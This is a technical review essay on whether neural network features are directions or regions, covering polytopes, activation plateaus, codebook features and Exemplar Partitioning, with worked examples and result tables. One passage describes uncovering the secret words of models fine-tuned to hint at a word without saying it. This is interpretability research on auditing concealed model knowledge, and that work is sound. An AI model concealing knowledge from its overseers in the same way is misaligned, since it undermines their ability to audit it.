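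Getting features from polytopes therefore requires grouping them. Earlier theory had mostly counted the linear regions, but *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) labels each region by the output class it leads to. Two regions with quite different contents get the same label if they lead to the same class, so this grouping can't recover features that the output class doesn't reveal.

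### Clusters of codes and crowded boundaries

Black and his colleagues turned to polytopes after scaling activations in InceptionV1, an image classifier. When they lengthened the activation for a picture of a cougar without changing its direction, the network classified the picture as a cheetah. If direction alone carried the meaning, the longer activation should have represented a cougar more strongly. This result led them to propose that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes with similar affine functions, and they tested three predictions on InceptionV1 and GPT2-small.

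The first prediction was that each such group would have a single meaning. They looked for groups with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds densely packed points. For GPT2-small, they took six tokens from each 1,024-token sequence and clustered them using all 3,072 activations in an MLP's hidden layer. Most clusters seemed to have one meaning, such as a type of animal in InceptionV1, or DNA strings or an emotional state in GPT2-small. They then clustered spline codes by Hamming distance and again found interpretable groups. In early layers, one cluster contained "http" and "https". Codes from the last three layers produced a cluster for references to figures and tables, and codes from the last four produced one for decimal points in numbers.

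Spline codes work even though they leave out how strongly each unit is on, because each digit records which side of a boundary the activation is on, and thousands of digits together confine it to a small part of the space. Clusters of codes are therefore largely clusters of nearby activations. The team points out that nearby activations tend to mean similar things in any network that computes a fairly smooth function, so any algorithm that groups sufficiently close points should work. The clusters show that similar inputs lie close together, which people who think features are directions also expect, but not that the polytope boundaries played any part. The team also judged the clusters by reading examples and gave no figure for how many had a single meaning.

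One of their tests favoured directions. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates activations as sums of non-negative parts, to look for 64 directions in layer 4 of GPT2-small. If meaning depended strongly on the polytope, even these directions should have had different meanings at different strengths, but most had only one. The team concluded that some feature directions are coherent across all the polytopes of a layer.

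The second prediction was that boundaries would be more crowded between different features than within one. Image classes stood in for features. For two activations x and y with codes c(x) and c(y), the team computed

density = Hamming distance between c(x) and c(y) / ‖x − y‖

In trained InceptionV1, the density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. An untrained copy showed no such difference. The difference was very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶), but the team calls it small, and the plot's vertical axis starts at 80% to make it visible. It was larger in later layers, as expected if early layers deal with lines and curves that carry little information about the class. When the team moved step by step from one image's activation to another's, the density peaked where the predicted class was changing most, but the team describes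 that trend as relatively weak.

Geometry alone could produce part of a gap this small. If random cuts pass through the origin, the chance that one separates two vectors at angle θ is θ/π, while the distance between two vectors of length r is 2r sin(θ/2). The ratio of chance to distance grows with the angle, and is about 4% higher at 70 degrees than at 40. Activations for images of different classes lie further apart, so they would show a slightly higher density of cuts even if the cuts had nothing to do with meaning. The untrained network is an imperfect check on this, because its later activations were nearly the same for every image.

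The evidence was weaker for the third prediction, that scaling an activation would change the predicted class where it crosses many boundaries. The team found a shell of crowded boundaries about halfway between an activation and the origin, in every direction they tried, even for random noise. An untrained network had no such shell. But scaling an activation up crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, and the predicted class still changed. This is how the cougar became a cheetah, so crowded boundaries don't obviously explain the example that motivated the approach.

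### Rescaling, and a duck on a sunny day

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that transformers rescale their activations. Each block brings the whole residual stream vector to a roughly fixed length before reading it. This makes a feature weaker or stronger without changing its direction, but it can move the activation across a boundary into a different polytope. The scaling factor depends on everything else in the activation, so it would be hard for training to control. Nanda therefore expected training to favour meaningful directions over meaningful polytopes.

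The unit ReLU(x₂ − 0.5) from the French example shows the problem. If the network first scales every activation to length 1, the French-only point (0, 1) is unchanged and turns the unit on. The point for red and French, (3, 1), moves to about (0.95, 0.32), and the unit stays off. Adding "red" switches off the French detector, even though the activation still points partly in the French direction.

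The team agreed that rescaling might create a bias towards directions, but replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. If every boundary passes through the origin, rescaling a vector never moves it across one, and the polytopes extend outwards without end and behave much like directions. For instance, the unit ReLU(x₂ − 0.2x₁) is on for both French inputs and off for red alone, whatever their length. The MLPs in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* have only such boundaries, because they have no constants b.

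In the residual stream, the same holds even for a unit with a constant. If the unit reads x after the network has scaled it to length 1, it turns on when

w·x + b‖x‖ > 0

and multiplying x by a positive number doesn't change the sign. For the French unit, with w = (0, 1) and b = −0.5, the condition picks out every vector within 60 degrees of the French direction. Normalisation therefore doesn't abolish the regions. It turns them into cones, and makes membership depend on how large "French" is compared with the rest of the activation. For a feature that is simply present or absent, that is an awkward boundary.

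Nanda also disputed the claim that directions are suitable only for linear networks. The team had argued that polytopes matter for whatever a perfectly linear model can't explain. He replied that viewing features as directions doesn't mean assuming the network is linear. On that view, the non-linear steps sit between layers with interpretable directions and turn the meaningful directions of one layer into new ones in the next, whereas a linear map could only recombine the old ones. He cited his own work tracing such steps in detail in a network that had learned modular addition. Every ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so the fact that they describe the computation exactly doesn't make them a good way to understand what the network has learned.

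This seems right, so an explanation based on polytopes has to predict something that one based on directions doesn't. Boundary density is the best candidate so far, but the effect is small.

In another objection, a reader asked how polytopes would help identify what pictures of sunny days have in common, which someone would need to know to add a sunny day to a picture of a duck. The team called this a major open question and conceded that clustering can't separate the features in a region whose single meaning combines several. Even a complete list of regions would therefore not identify the sunny ones. They suggested looking for directions among the spline codes, so that "sunny" might correspond to a set of units that tend to switch together. But they strongly expected such directions to interact, in which case adding them would not always work.

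### Flat, jump, flat

Researchers look for stable regions by changing an activation and measuring the effect on later layers, without examining individual units. In an early experiment, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024, *Activation plateaus and sensitive directions in GPT2*) fed GPT2-small ten-token excerpts from web pages and changed the residual stream at the last token, early in the model. They pushed each activation in a random direction while keeping its length constant, and compared the model's next-word predictions with the originals. The predictions barely changed until the activation had turned by about 40 degrees. When they started from artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the predictions changed as soon as the activation began to turn. Real activations therefore seemed to sit in the middle of a plateau, a region where moving the activation has little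 effect on the predictions.

KL divergence, the standard way of comparing two sets of probabilities used in this work, may exaggerate the flatness. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found that it produces a step even when the push comes just before the output, where no layers remain to create a plateau. They preferred to measure the distance between activations after the last layer, which shows a gentle slope at the beginning of the curve instead of a flat line. The contrast between real and artificial starting points remains, because both are measured the same way.

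Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved from one real activation to another instead. They took two prompts and recorded the activations A and B at the last token after the first layer. Then they ran the first prompt again and again, each time replacing A with

A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. If F is the function from this activation to the one after the last layer, the change in output is

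d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

One pair of prompts consisted of "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very". In Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, d(α) for this pair stayed low at first, jumped somewhere in the middle and then levelled off. The model's preference for one predicted next word over the other changed in the same way. For a pair about opening a dusty book that differed only in "mist" and "dust", d(α) was nearly a straight line. Janiak and colleagues concluded that the first two prompts lie in different stable regions, with a boundary between them, and that the other two lie in the same region.

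They then repeated the measurement for 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token excerpts from English books, in five models from the OLMo and Qwen2 families with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The typical curve had a sharper jump in larger models, and the jump sharpened during training. Models with random weights gave nearly straight lines. The sharpening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo than in the 7-billion one. To see whole regions, the team took a plane through three real activations and coloured each point by how similar its output was to each of the three original outputs. The colours blended smoothly before training but formed solid patches with narrow borders afterwards. In some planes, a patch seemed to split in two as training went on.

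Stable regions appear to be much larger than polytopes. Qwen2 has no ReLU units, but each unit has a gate whose sign can serve as its on/off state. Between α = 0 and α = 1, hundreds or thousands of the 4,864 gates in the last MLP of Qwen2-0.5B changed sign, while the output usually jumped once. Janiak and colleagues infer that one stable region contains many polytopes.

The count compares only the two ends of the path, so it doesn't show where the gates changed. If they all changed during the jump, each plateau might lie within a single polytope, as defined by these gates. Experiments on GPT-2 Large in 2025 measured the changes step by step. In most layers, the number of gates that switched per unit of distance rose moderately at the jump. It did not rise this way elsewhere or for pairs without a jump. So polytope boundaries are denser at the borders of stable regions, but many also lie inside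 the regions. This fits the prediction by Black and his colleagues better than their own results on image classes did.

### What a straight line means

The inference from these curves to regions is less secure than the curves themselves. Janiak and colleagues plot d(α)/d(1), so every curve ends at 1 however much the output changed. Suppose d(1) is 2 for the mist-and-dust pair and 100 for another pair. If both curves are straight, they look identical in the plot. But the output hardly changed in the first case, as it should inside a stable region, while in the second it changed a great deal at a steady rate, as it would if there were no stable regions.

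For similar prompts in a trained model, the study takes a straight line to mean that the two activations share a region, whereas for a model with random weights, it takes a straight line to mean that the model has no regions. Either interpretation may be correct, but checking this requires the unscaled distances. The jumps are more reliable evidence, because dividing by a constant can't turn a straight line into a jump.

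The evidence that regions follow meaning is also weak. The team chose the similar and dissimilar pairs by hand. They counted "flipped through pages of" and "flipped through pages in" as similar, and "picked up the phone to call her" and "picked up the phone to call him" as dissimilar, though one could easily argue the opposite. In a larger comparison, they measured the steepest slope of the scaled curve, which is 1 for a straight line. Pairs with a slope below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and pairs with a slope above 10 ended in different ones. The team takes this as support for a link with meaning, but the excerpts with low slopes often had nothing in common except the last token. In one pair, one excerpt describes someone striking up a tune and the other describes someone selling furniture, and both end in "the".

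One layer into the model, the activation at a token probably reflects that token more than the words before it. The experiment with unrelated excerpts also keeps the earlier words of the first prompt and replaces only the activation at the last token. So most of the 1,000 curves show what happens when one final word turns into another in a fixed context. Regions for words would be a discovery about the model, but a more modest one than regions for meanings. When the team repeated the experiment at layer 7 of a larger Qwen2 model, the curves were smoother but still had a clear jump. In the workshop abstract *Boundaries of stable regions in activation space of LLMs become sharper* (2024), the same team wrote only that the regions "may correspond to semantic distinctions".

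Janiak and colleagues mention similar results for GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not for Gemma, and don't explain the exception. A capable model without plateaus would seriously undermine the claim that every good language model needs them. But Gemma's apparent lack of plateaus may be due to the method. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, report plateaus in Gemma-2-9B. They rotated activations, keeping their length constant, instead of moving them along a straight line, and compared activations in the second-to-last layer.

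### Error correction, one layer at a time

Heimersheim and Mendel's explanation for why a network would ignore small changes starts from the interference that comes with superposition. When a network computes new features from noisy readings, the errors can accumulate from layer to layer until they swamp the signal. Such a network needs to suppress small errors while letting real features through, as the ReLU did in the pentagon example.

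A threshold on each feature would explain the plateaus. Heimersheim and Mendel assume that about 100 features out of perhaps 20,000 are present in a typical activation. A random push would then add a little to very many features. A push of length 50 adds only about 1.8 in each direction when spread evenly over 768 perpendicular directions, but it adds 5 to each feature when concentrated on 100 features. With a threshold of 3, only the concentrated push would change the output.

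As predicted, pushing one real activation towards another, which should involve relatively few features, ended the plateau sooner than pushing it towards a random point. But Heimersheim later noted that he had become less confident in this result, because a better choice of random directions might explain most of the difference. According to the report, the plateaus may also have a trivial explanation, such as GPT-2 behaving strangely on activations it never normally produces.

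Plateaus could also arise in a network without superposition. A model that predicts text well must produce similar outputs for many slightly different inputs, so its output has to be fairly flat around real activations. And if the model reads information along particular directions, a random change to the activations will mostly miss them. Heimersheim accepted that his results can't distinguish these explanations from superposition, but added that good performance explains only why a model *should* ignore small changes, not how it does so.

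*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) offers looser support. The researchers moved the residual stream to unusual points in a plane that captures much of its variation, then followed it through later layers. It tended to drift back towards its usual path, most reliably after changes in the middle layers. The paper describes this as possible self-correction, but the usual path was an average over inputs. A network that corrects errors should return an activation to where it belongs for that particular input, and a return to the average could equally mean that the network has lost information about the input.

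The 2025 experiments on GPT-2 Large give the clearest account of how plateaus arise. The plateaus become flatter, and the jump between them sharper, with every layer between the change and the measurement, so no single layer creates them. Holding the outputs of the attention heads at their average over the whole path hardly changed the curves, but doing the same to the MLPs removed the plateaus. A version of the model without layer normalisation had almost the same curves. Within the MLPs, small changes in the input had their largest effect at the jump.

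Weak distortion in each layer is enough to produce a sharp boundary. For example, let t be the position on the path from A to B, and suppose each layer replaces t with 3t² − 2t³. This function is only moderately steeper than a straight line in the middle, and it is flat at the ends. Over five layers, a point that starts at 0.4 moves to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03, while a point that starts nearby at 0.6 ends up near the opposite end of the path, at 0.97.

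If this account is right, it weakens the idea that a layer has its own partition. The same activations can have no visible boundary between them two layers later and a sharp one 20 layers later. For a given prompt, a stable region is a property of a stretch of the network, not of the activation space alone. This is compatible with error correction, since many small corrections can add up to a large one, but it is also compatible with any network that gradually settles on one of several answers.

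### Activations made from latents

If features are directions, it should be possible to build a realistic activation by adding some of them together. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this with a sparse autoencoder for GPT2-small. They replaced the latents active in a real activation, about 21 on average, with others, and gave each replacement the original's value. In a simple version, each replacement was about as common as the original. In a structured version, they replaced the strongest latent in the same way, then chose the others so that their angles to the new strongest latent matched the angles in the real activation.

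They then pushed real activations towards these artificial ones, in steps of 0.5, and recorded the step at which the output changed fastest. They compared the results using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and is 0 when the distributions are identical.

| Push towards | Average step of fastest change | Difference from real targets |
|---|---|---|
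| Another real activation | 41.1 | 0 |
| Structured sum of latents | 43.5 | 0.11 |
| Simple sum of latents | 49.6 | 0.28 |
| Random point with matching mean and covariance | 52.5 | 0.45 |

The structured sums came close to real activations, and Giglemiani and colleagues concluded that an activation is more than a "bag" of latents. But part of their advantage over the simple sums came from distance, because the simple sums lay further from the starting point and the output took longer to change. When the team divided every path into 100 equal parts, whatever its length, the structured sums scored 0.22 and the simple ones 0.27. Latents picked at random scored 0.19, better than both. On this test, the careful matching made no clear difference, although any sum of latents was more realistic than a random point, which scored 0.62.

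The other experiment bears more directly on regions. The team *started* from each kind of activation, moved towards random points and measured how soon the output had changed by a fixed amount. The output changed most slowly around real activations. It changed no more slowly around structured sums than around random points, and it changed faster around simple sums. Errors in the autoencoder can't explain much of this, because its reconstructions of real activations had plateaus too. Combinations of the same directions can therefore reach the plateaus, but only when the latents occur together as they do in real text.

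This result is hard to explain with a simple theory of independent features. If each latent had its own threshold and nothing else mattered, an artificial combination should be about as stable as a real one. Instead, the model seems to be stable around combinations it learned in training. A partition describes this naturally, with one region for each familiar combination, but a directions account can also describe it if it adds rules for which features go together. Autoencoder latents may also be poor copies of the model's real features, and the experiment covers only one layer of one small model. The result is therefore evidence against treating arbitrary sums of latents as equivalent to real activations, but it doesn't show whether the network stores a separate region for every combination.

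### From plateaus to features

A plateau in the output doesn't imply a discrete feature inside the network. Suppose one layer stores temperature as a continuous number, and a later layer turns it into the word "cold" or "hot". The output then has two plateaus with a jump between them, even though the feature in the earlier layer is continuous. A discrete feature can also fail to produce a boundary. Whether a text is in French may be a discrete feature, but if the prompt ends in "2 + 2 =", changing the language may not affect the next word. A single jump between two prompts can also involve any number of features. The words "very" and "in" differ in grammatical role, in meaning and in what tends to follow them, so a path that changes all of these together can't show which one mattered.

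Ordinary pairs of prompts don't isolate a single property. A better test changes one known property and keeps the rest fixed. The work on the weekday circle in Llama came close to this, and the insensitive spots it found match a discrete feature that researchers had identified by other means.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took a different approach and measured the *shape* of the plateau. They built directions for concepts such as wealth, gender and programming languages by subtracting average activations for matched prompts, such as "She ran home" from "He ran home". They turned activations from 30 short web excerpts towards one such direction, towards another, or towards a mixture, and recorded the angle at which the output had changed by a set amount. For a push with components v₁ and v₂ along the two directions, their model puts the edge of the plateau where

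|v₁/a₁|^p + |v₂/a₂|^p = 1

Here a₁ and a₂ are the pushes needed to reach the plateau's edge along each direction alone. With p = 2, the edge is an ellipse. An ellipse has no more axes than the space has dimensions, so it can't single out the many extra directions that superposition requires. As p grows, the ellipse becomes more like a rectangle. A perfect rectangle would mean that each feature has its own threshold and the plateau ends as soon as either feature crosses its threshold. The network's own behaviour would then divide the space with one cut per feature, without a researcher having to draw the cuts.

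For wealth and gender in Gemma-2-9B, p was 2.40. Across six models, the concept directions gave about 2.3. Values were smaller, but still above 2, for autoencoder directions, which the team tested only in Gemma, and for directions found by searching for the largest effect on later layers. Random directions and the main axes of variation gave about 2. In a toy network with known features, p was above 2 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as the team rotated away from them.

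This is the best evidence so far that the regions around real activations have something to do with features, and it ties the regions to feature *directions*. The effect is small, however. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to go further than a pure push by a factor of

2^(1/2 − 1/p)

which is about 1.05 when p is 2.3. For a rectangle it would be 1.41. The measured plateaus are therefore much closer to ellipses than to boxes. Some of the rounding may come from the measurement, since the team placed the edge where the output had already made half of its smaller maximum change, and smooth thresholds would round the corners further. But a network that switched discrete features on and off independently, at sharp borders, should leave squarer corners than these.

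## The case that coarse clusters are enough

A partition could be useful even if the network does nothing special at its borders. If the most important fact about an activation is which of a few thousand groups it belongs to, researchers could find features by sorting activations into those groups and ignoring the borders. The strictest test of this idea is to make a network run using only the group each activation belongs to.

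### Networks that run on stored codes

*Codebook Features* describes such an experiment. The researchers inserted codebooks, which are lists of stored vectors or "codes", at points inside a transformer. A codebook compares each activation a with every code c_i by cosine similarity, picks the k most similar codes and passes on their sum:

a → Σ_{i in S} c_i

Here S is the set of the k chosen codes. Each code is either in the sum at full strength or absent, which the team calls a view of features as points rather than directions. One of its attractions is that codes outside the chosen k add nothing to the sum, so they can't carry information that a researcher overlooks. A sparse autoencoder with a sparsity penalty may leave many latents at small values, which can carry such information.

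The number of regions depends on k. With 10,000 codes and k = 1, the codebook divides activations into 10,000 regions, and identifying one takes at most 14 bits. With k = 8, there are more than 10²⁷ possible sums, and identifying one takes 91 bits. Both bit counts are tiny compared with the 16,384 bits in a vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each, but only k = 1 gives a coarse partition.

The team fine-tuned existing networks with the codebooks in place, so the remaining weights could adapt. One test used sequences from an artificial system with 100 states, each written as two digits. Each state could be followed by any of ten others, so a randomly chosen next state would be valid 10% of the time.

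| Where the codebooks were | Codes chosen (k) | Valid next states |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | – | 96.8% |
| Attention heads | 1 | 96.4% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 1 | 63.7% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 4 | 76.3% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 16 | 91.5% |
| Attention heads and MLPs | 128 | 95.8% |

With a single code at every attention head and MLP, the network lost about a third of its accuracy, but its codes were easy to interpret. Codes for a particular state had an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best single neuron at the same recall. When the researchers replaced one state's codes in the MLP layers with another's, the network's predictions moved almost entirely to the other state. But the system is always in exactly one state, and mutually exclusive features are the easiest case for a partition.

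Real text is harder to model with codebooks. An ordinary network with 410 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, predicted 50.5% of next tokens correctly. With a codebook on each attention head and k = 8, it predicted 46.7%, about the same as an ordinary network with 160 million parameters. Raising k to 64 increased accuracy to 48.4%.

That is a modest loss for such a severe restriction, but it doesn't show that a coarse partition of the residual stream would do as well. The codebooks are applied to the output of each attention head, before the outputs are summed in the stream. With 16 heads per layer and eight codes per head, each layer adds 128 codes. The experiment therefore supports discrete parts that combine by addition, which is different from assigning each activation to a single region.

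It is also weak evidence about networks that nobody has retrained. When the team froze the original weights and trained only the codes, accuracy on the Wikipedia text was 31.2%, compared with 46.2% when it trained the whole network. Training the codes only to imitate the activations gave 28.4%. The team didn't tune these versions thoroughly, but the gap is large. The team also acknowledges that the method interprets a new network rather than the original. Many codes in the larger model also "appear uninterpretable at a glance", according to a summary from the Stanford AI Lab.

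### How Exemplar Partitioning builds its regions

Other researchers have clustered the activations a network already produces, without changing the network. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (2022) sorted each layer's word vectors into 1,000 groups by hierarchical clustering, and people then labelled the groups by hand. *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (2025) used k-means because hierarchical clustering did not scale to large collections, but warned that k-means assumes round clusters and may miss irregular borders.

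Rumbelow's Exemplar Partitioning needs even less machinery. It starts by subtracting the average activation μ from each activation a and scaling the result to length 1:

x = (a − μ) / ‖a − μ‖

Subtracting the average activation removes a large component that activations tend to share, which would otherwise make them look more alike than they should. Scaling the result to length 1 discards an activation's distance from the average and keeps only its direction from it. Two vectors of length 1 are close exactly when their cosine similarity is high.

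The user then chooses a percentile p, and the method sets the distance threshold so that p% of sampled pairs of activations are closer together than the threshold. A small p gives a low threshold and many regions.

Each activation then joins the nearest exemplar's region, or starts a new one if no exemplar lies within the threshold. This procedure, called leader clustering, computes no gradients and never moves an exemplar. Each region also stores a count and a running average of its members.

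Building stops when a whole batch produces no new region. In Rumbelow's main dictionaries, a batch contains 128 sequences of 128 tokens, or 16,384 activations. A batch that produces no new region means that new regions have become rare, but more could still appear. If one activation in 5,000 still started a new region, about 4% of batches would produce none, so a build that runs through hundreds of batches could stop early by chance.

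Once the dictionary is complete, a new activation goes to the region of its nearest exemplar, even if it lies further away than the threshold. The regions are therefore Voronoi cells, with one peculiarity. Because all exemplars have length 1, the border between exemplars e_i and e_j is the set of points where

(e_i − e_j)·x = 0

Every border passes through the average activation, and every region is a cone extending outwards from it. The method therefore sorts activations by their direction from that average, even though it belongs to the side of the debate that favours regions.

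Rumbelow built her best-tested dictionary on layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it, the version of Gemma-2-2B trained to follow instructions. With p = 1, the method produced 5,796 regions from 3.6 million activations. The sparse autoencoders she compares it with used about four billion activations, roughly 1,100 times as many. The difference in computation is smaller, because her method has to compare activations with a growing list of exemplars.

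If activations formed equal, well-separated clumps, a threshold at the first percentile would produce about 100 regions, because 1% of pairs would share a clump. The actual number was 58 times higher. Either the clumps are very unequal in size, or the activations spread out without clear gaps. Without gaps, many borders would be arbitrary, set by the threshold and the order of the stream.

Rumbelow treats the final number of regions as a measure of how varied a kind of text is. With a threshold of p = 8 calibrated on general text, layer 20 of the base model needed 42 regions for code, 54 for mathematics and 89 for chat. Some of the difference may come from the stopping rule, because shorter texts make smaller batches, which are more likely to contain nothing new.

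### Finding without taking apart

In the forum post that introduced the method, Rumbelow argues that sparse autoencoders combine two aims, reconstructing the activation and using few latents. Both aims make sense for breaking an activation into parts, but they make less sense for finding inputs that have something in common or seeing what changed when a model received more training. For these last two purposes, it may be enough to know which activations lie close together.

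One of her experiments supports this using region membership alone. She gave two instruction-tuned models 2,352 prompts, about half of them harmful requests, and partitioned the activations at the final token without using labels for which prompts were harmful. At layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it, the partition had 162 regions, and 99.2% of the harmful prompts fell in regions that contained no benign prompts.

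The two kinds of prompt came from different datasets, so they might have differed in style as well as harmfulness. Clustering the prompts by their words and word pairs, with nearly the same number of clusters, put only 27% of the harmful ones in wholly harmful clusters, though a better text classifier might separate more of them. The base model is the more convincing control, because it was given the same prompts and didn't separate them nearly as well at any layer.

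But no single region corresponded to harmfulness. Gemma had 37 wholly harmful regions and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had 91, and these could be grouped only by using the labels. The experiment shows that harmfulness strongly affects where these activations lie, but a single hyperplane might separate the harmful activations from the harmless ones just as well.

Rumbelow also tried to discover the secret words of 21 versions of Gemma-2-9B-it, each of which other researchers had trained to hint at a word without ever using it. She partitioned activations at the two fixed tokens that open each of the model's replies, then looked for regions that contained activations from the retrained model and none from the original. To interpret such a region, she ranked the whole vocabulary by similarity to the region's mean. The secret word ranked first for at least one region in 12 of the 21 models, and in the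 top four in 17. For "book" and "song", the best regions gave related words, such as "novels" and "musicians". For "rock" and "salt", she found nothing.

These successes involved some hindsight, because Rumbelow used the known secret to choose which candidate region to report. A fixed rule that checked only the two regions with the largest excess of retrained activations found the word among the top four in 13 models. The set-up also suits clustering unusually well, because the opening tokens were always the same and both models read the same transcripts. The secret word was therefore probably one of the largest remaining differences between the activations, and subtracting one model's average activations from the other's might have revealed it too.

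A reader of the forum post asked why anyone needs unsupervised methods if supervised ones, which learn from labelled examples, take little compute and work better. Rumbelow replied that labelled examples cover only what their makers thought of. A probe trained on some kinds of harmful request may miss a kind that nobody included, and testing won't reveal this if the test set omits it too. This is a good reason to explore without labels, but it applies equally to sparse autoencoders.

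### Detecting 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) provides a larger test, using 500 concepts from published descriptions of sparse autoencoder latents. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training texts that included it, and the model under study wrote 72 without it. A separate evaluation set also contained harder negatives, which use a related word in an unrelated sense.

A detection method gives each text a score, and AUROC measures how well the scores separate texts with the concept from texts without it. It is the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, with ties counted as half. A perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5.

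For each concept, Rumbelow used the training texts to choose the best of her 5,796 regions, then tested that region on the evaluation texts. Wu and colleagues had chosen latents by the same rule. These are the averages at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-it:

| Method | What the labels are for | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Computing a direction | 0.946 |
| Linear probe | Training a direction | 0.946 |
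| Exemplar Partitioning | Choosing a region | 0.937 |
| Bag of words | Training on word counts | 0.931 |
| Sparse autoencoder, best latent | Choosing a latent | 0.911 |
| Sparse autoencoder, original latent | Nothing | 0.755 |

A method that needs no training and only a fraction of the data therefore beats the autoencoder and comes close to the probes. This is a good result, but the regions play only a small part in it, because Rumbelow scored texts by the cosine similarity between their activations and the chosen region's mean. The borders between regions don't affect the score, so an activation can score highly while belonging to another region.

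The region's mean is being used as a direction, and simple algebra shows which one. Suppose a region contains a share q of all activations and has the mean m, while the remaining activations have the mean r. The overall mean is then μ = qm + (1 − q)r, which gives

m − μ = (1 − q)(m − r)

The vector from the overall mean to the region's mean is therefore the difference in means between the region and everything else, apart from its length and a small change caused by the scaling to length 1. The top row of the table uses the same formula with labelled texts in place of a region, so the comparison between 0.937 and 0.946 is between two directions of the same kind, one from a cluster and one from labels. It suggests that clustering is an easy way to find directions, which is consistent with the view that features are directions.

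The forum post gives an earlier score of 0.881 for a dictionary built with the same percentile and the same 3.6 million activations. The regions had presumably changed little, so most of the improvement probably came from how Rumbelow read them.

The comparison also puts the autoencoder at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues used autoencoders trained on the base model because none were available for the instruction-tuned model, whereas Rumbelow built her regions from the instruction-tuned model's activations. The scoring adds to the disadvantage because these latents output exactly zero below a cut-off. A latent that is zero on every text without the concept and on 20% of the texts with it has an AUROC of 0.90, even if its values below the cut-off would have ranked the remaining texts perfectly. Cosine similarity has no cut-off, so it can rank all the texts.

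The bag-of-words result is a more serious problem for all the methods, because it comes from counting words without using the model's activations, yet it is only 0.006 below the regions' score. Wu and colleagues attribute this success to statistical biases in text written by language models, and they acknowledge that the descriptions of latents tend towards single words and miss more abstract ideas. Most of the ordinary texts without the concept also had a different author from the texts with it, so a detector could succeed by distinguishing the authors. A region can therefore score highly on this benchmark by responding to little more than the right vocabulary.

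Drawing the concepts from latents should favour autoencoders, which makes their lower performance more striking. But the original latents scored 0.755, which suggests that many of the descriptions were poor. Because every concept began as a description of a single direction, the benchmark can't show whether regions capture anything that a dictionary of directions would miss. It also doesn't test whether a region separates a concept from the other things in the same activation.

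### Red, with blue in brackets

Rumbelow tested this in a small experiment with colours. She wrote 300 prompts such as "40 (blue) red", each with a number from 0 to 99, a colour in brackets and a different colour at the end. She used three colours, with 50 prompts for each of the six ordered pairs. She partitioned the activations at the final token in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using thresholds calibrated on the same prompts.

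She compared the regions with the colours using the adjusted Rand index, which measures how consistently two groupings put the same prompts together. Identical groupings score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.

| Regions | Agreement with the final colour | Agreement with the ordered pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 29 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

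With three regions, the partition sorts the prompts perfectly by their final colour. Any partition that does this scores 0.57 against the six pairs, which explains the 0.57 in the same row. With seven regions, the partition almost matches the ordered pairs. With 29, it must be splitting the prompts by their numbers, because only the numbers vary within a pair.

No threshold sorts the prompts by the colour in brackets. Once the regions are fine enough, "blue in brackets" corresponds to two of them, one for (blue) red and one for (blue) yellow. Someone who knows what to look for can combine them, but the partition doesn't show that they belong together. The right threshold is also hard to recognise without knowing how many combinations to expect. Seven regions look almost perfect because Rumbelow knew that there were six pairs, but nobody knows the number for ordinary text.

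In a second version with 200 prompts, yellow appeared only in brackets. The coarse setting produced one region for red and one for blue. Yellow had no region of its own, although half the prompts contained it. The finer setting only split the red and blue regions in two, according to whether the prompt contained yellow.

The activations did contain the missing colour. In the version with three regions, the nearest exemplar always matched the final colour, the second nearest matched the colour in brackets, and the furthest matched the colour that didn't appear. The information is lost only when one keeps the nearest region and discards the other distances. But a list of all the distances isn't a partition, and Rumbelow points out that it isn't a sum of features either. The experiment doesn't test whether each of the two colours adds its own vector to the activation.

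### The heaviest feature first

According to Rumbelow, two activations lie close together when they share their most heavily weighted features. A coarse region therefore contains activations with the same heaviest feature, and finer regions divide these by progressively lighter features, which is why the number of regions multiplies. She states that the method never recovers the separate features.

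A small example shows why. Take three independent yes-or-no features at right angles to one another. The heaviest adds 3 to an activation when present and −3 when absent, the next adds 2 or −2, and the lightest adds 1 or −1. If every combination is equally common, the eight activations average zero and all have the same length, so centring and scaling leave their arrangement unchanged. The squared length is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. If two activations differ in some of the features, their cosine similarity is

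1 − 2D/14

where D adds up the squared weights of the features that differ. It is 0.86 if only the lightest differs, 0.43 if only the middle one does, 0.29 if both of those differ, and −0.29 if only the heaviest does. An activation joins an existing region when its similarity to the exemplar is high enough, so the cut-off decides which differences the partition ignores.

| Similarity needed to join a region | Regions | Features the regions separate |
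|---|---|---|
| Between −0.29 and 0.29 | 2 | The heaviest |
| Between 0.43 and 0.86 | 4 | The two heaviest |
| Above 0.86 | 8 | All three |

For cut-offs between 0.29 and 0.43, the result depends on which activations arrive first. No cut-off gives two regions that separate the activations by the middle or lightest feature, just as no threshold sorted the prompts by the colour in brackets.

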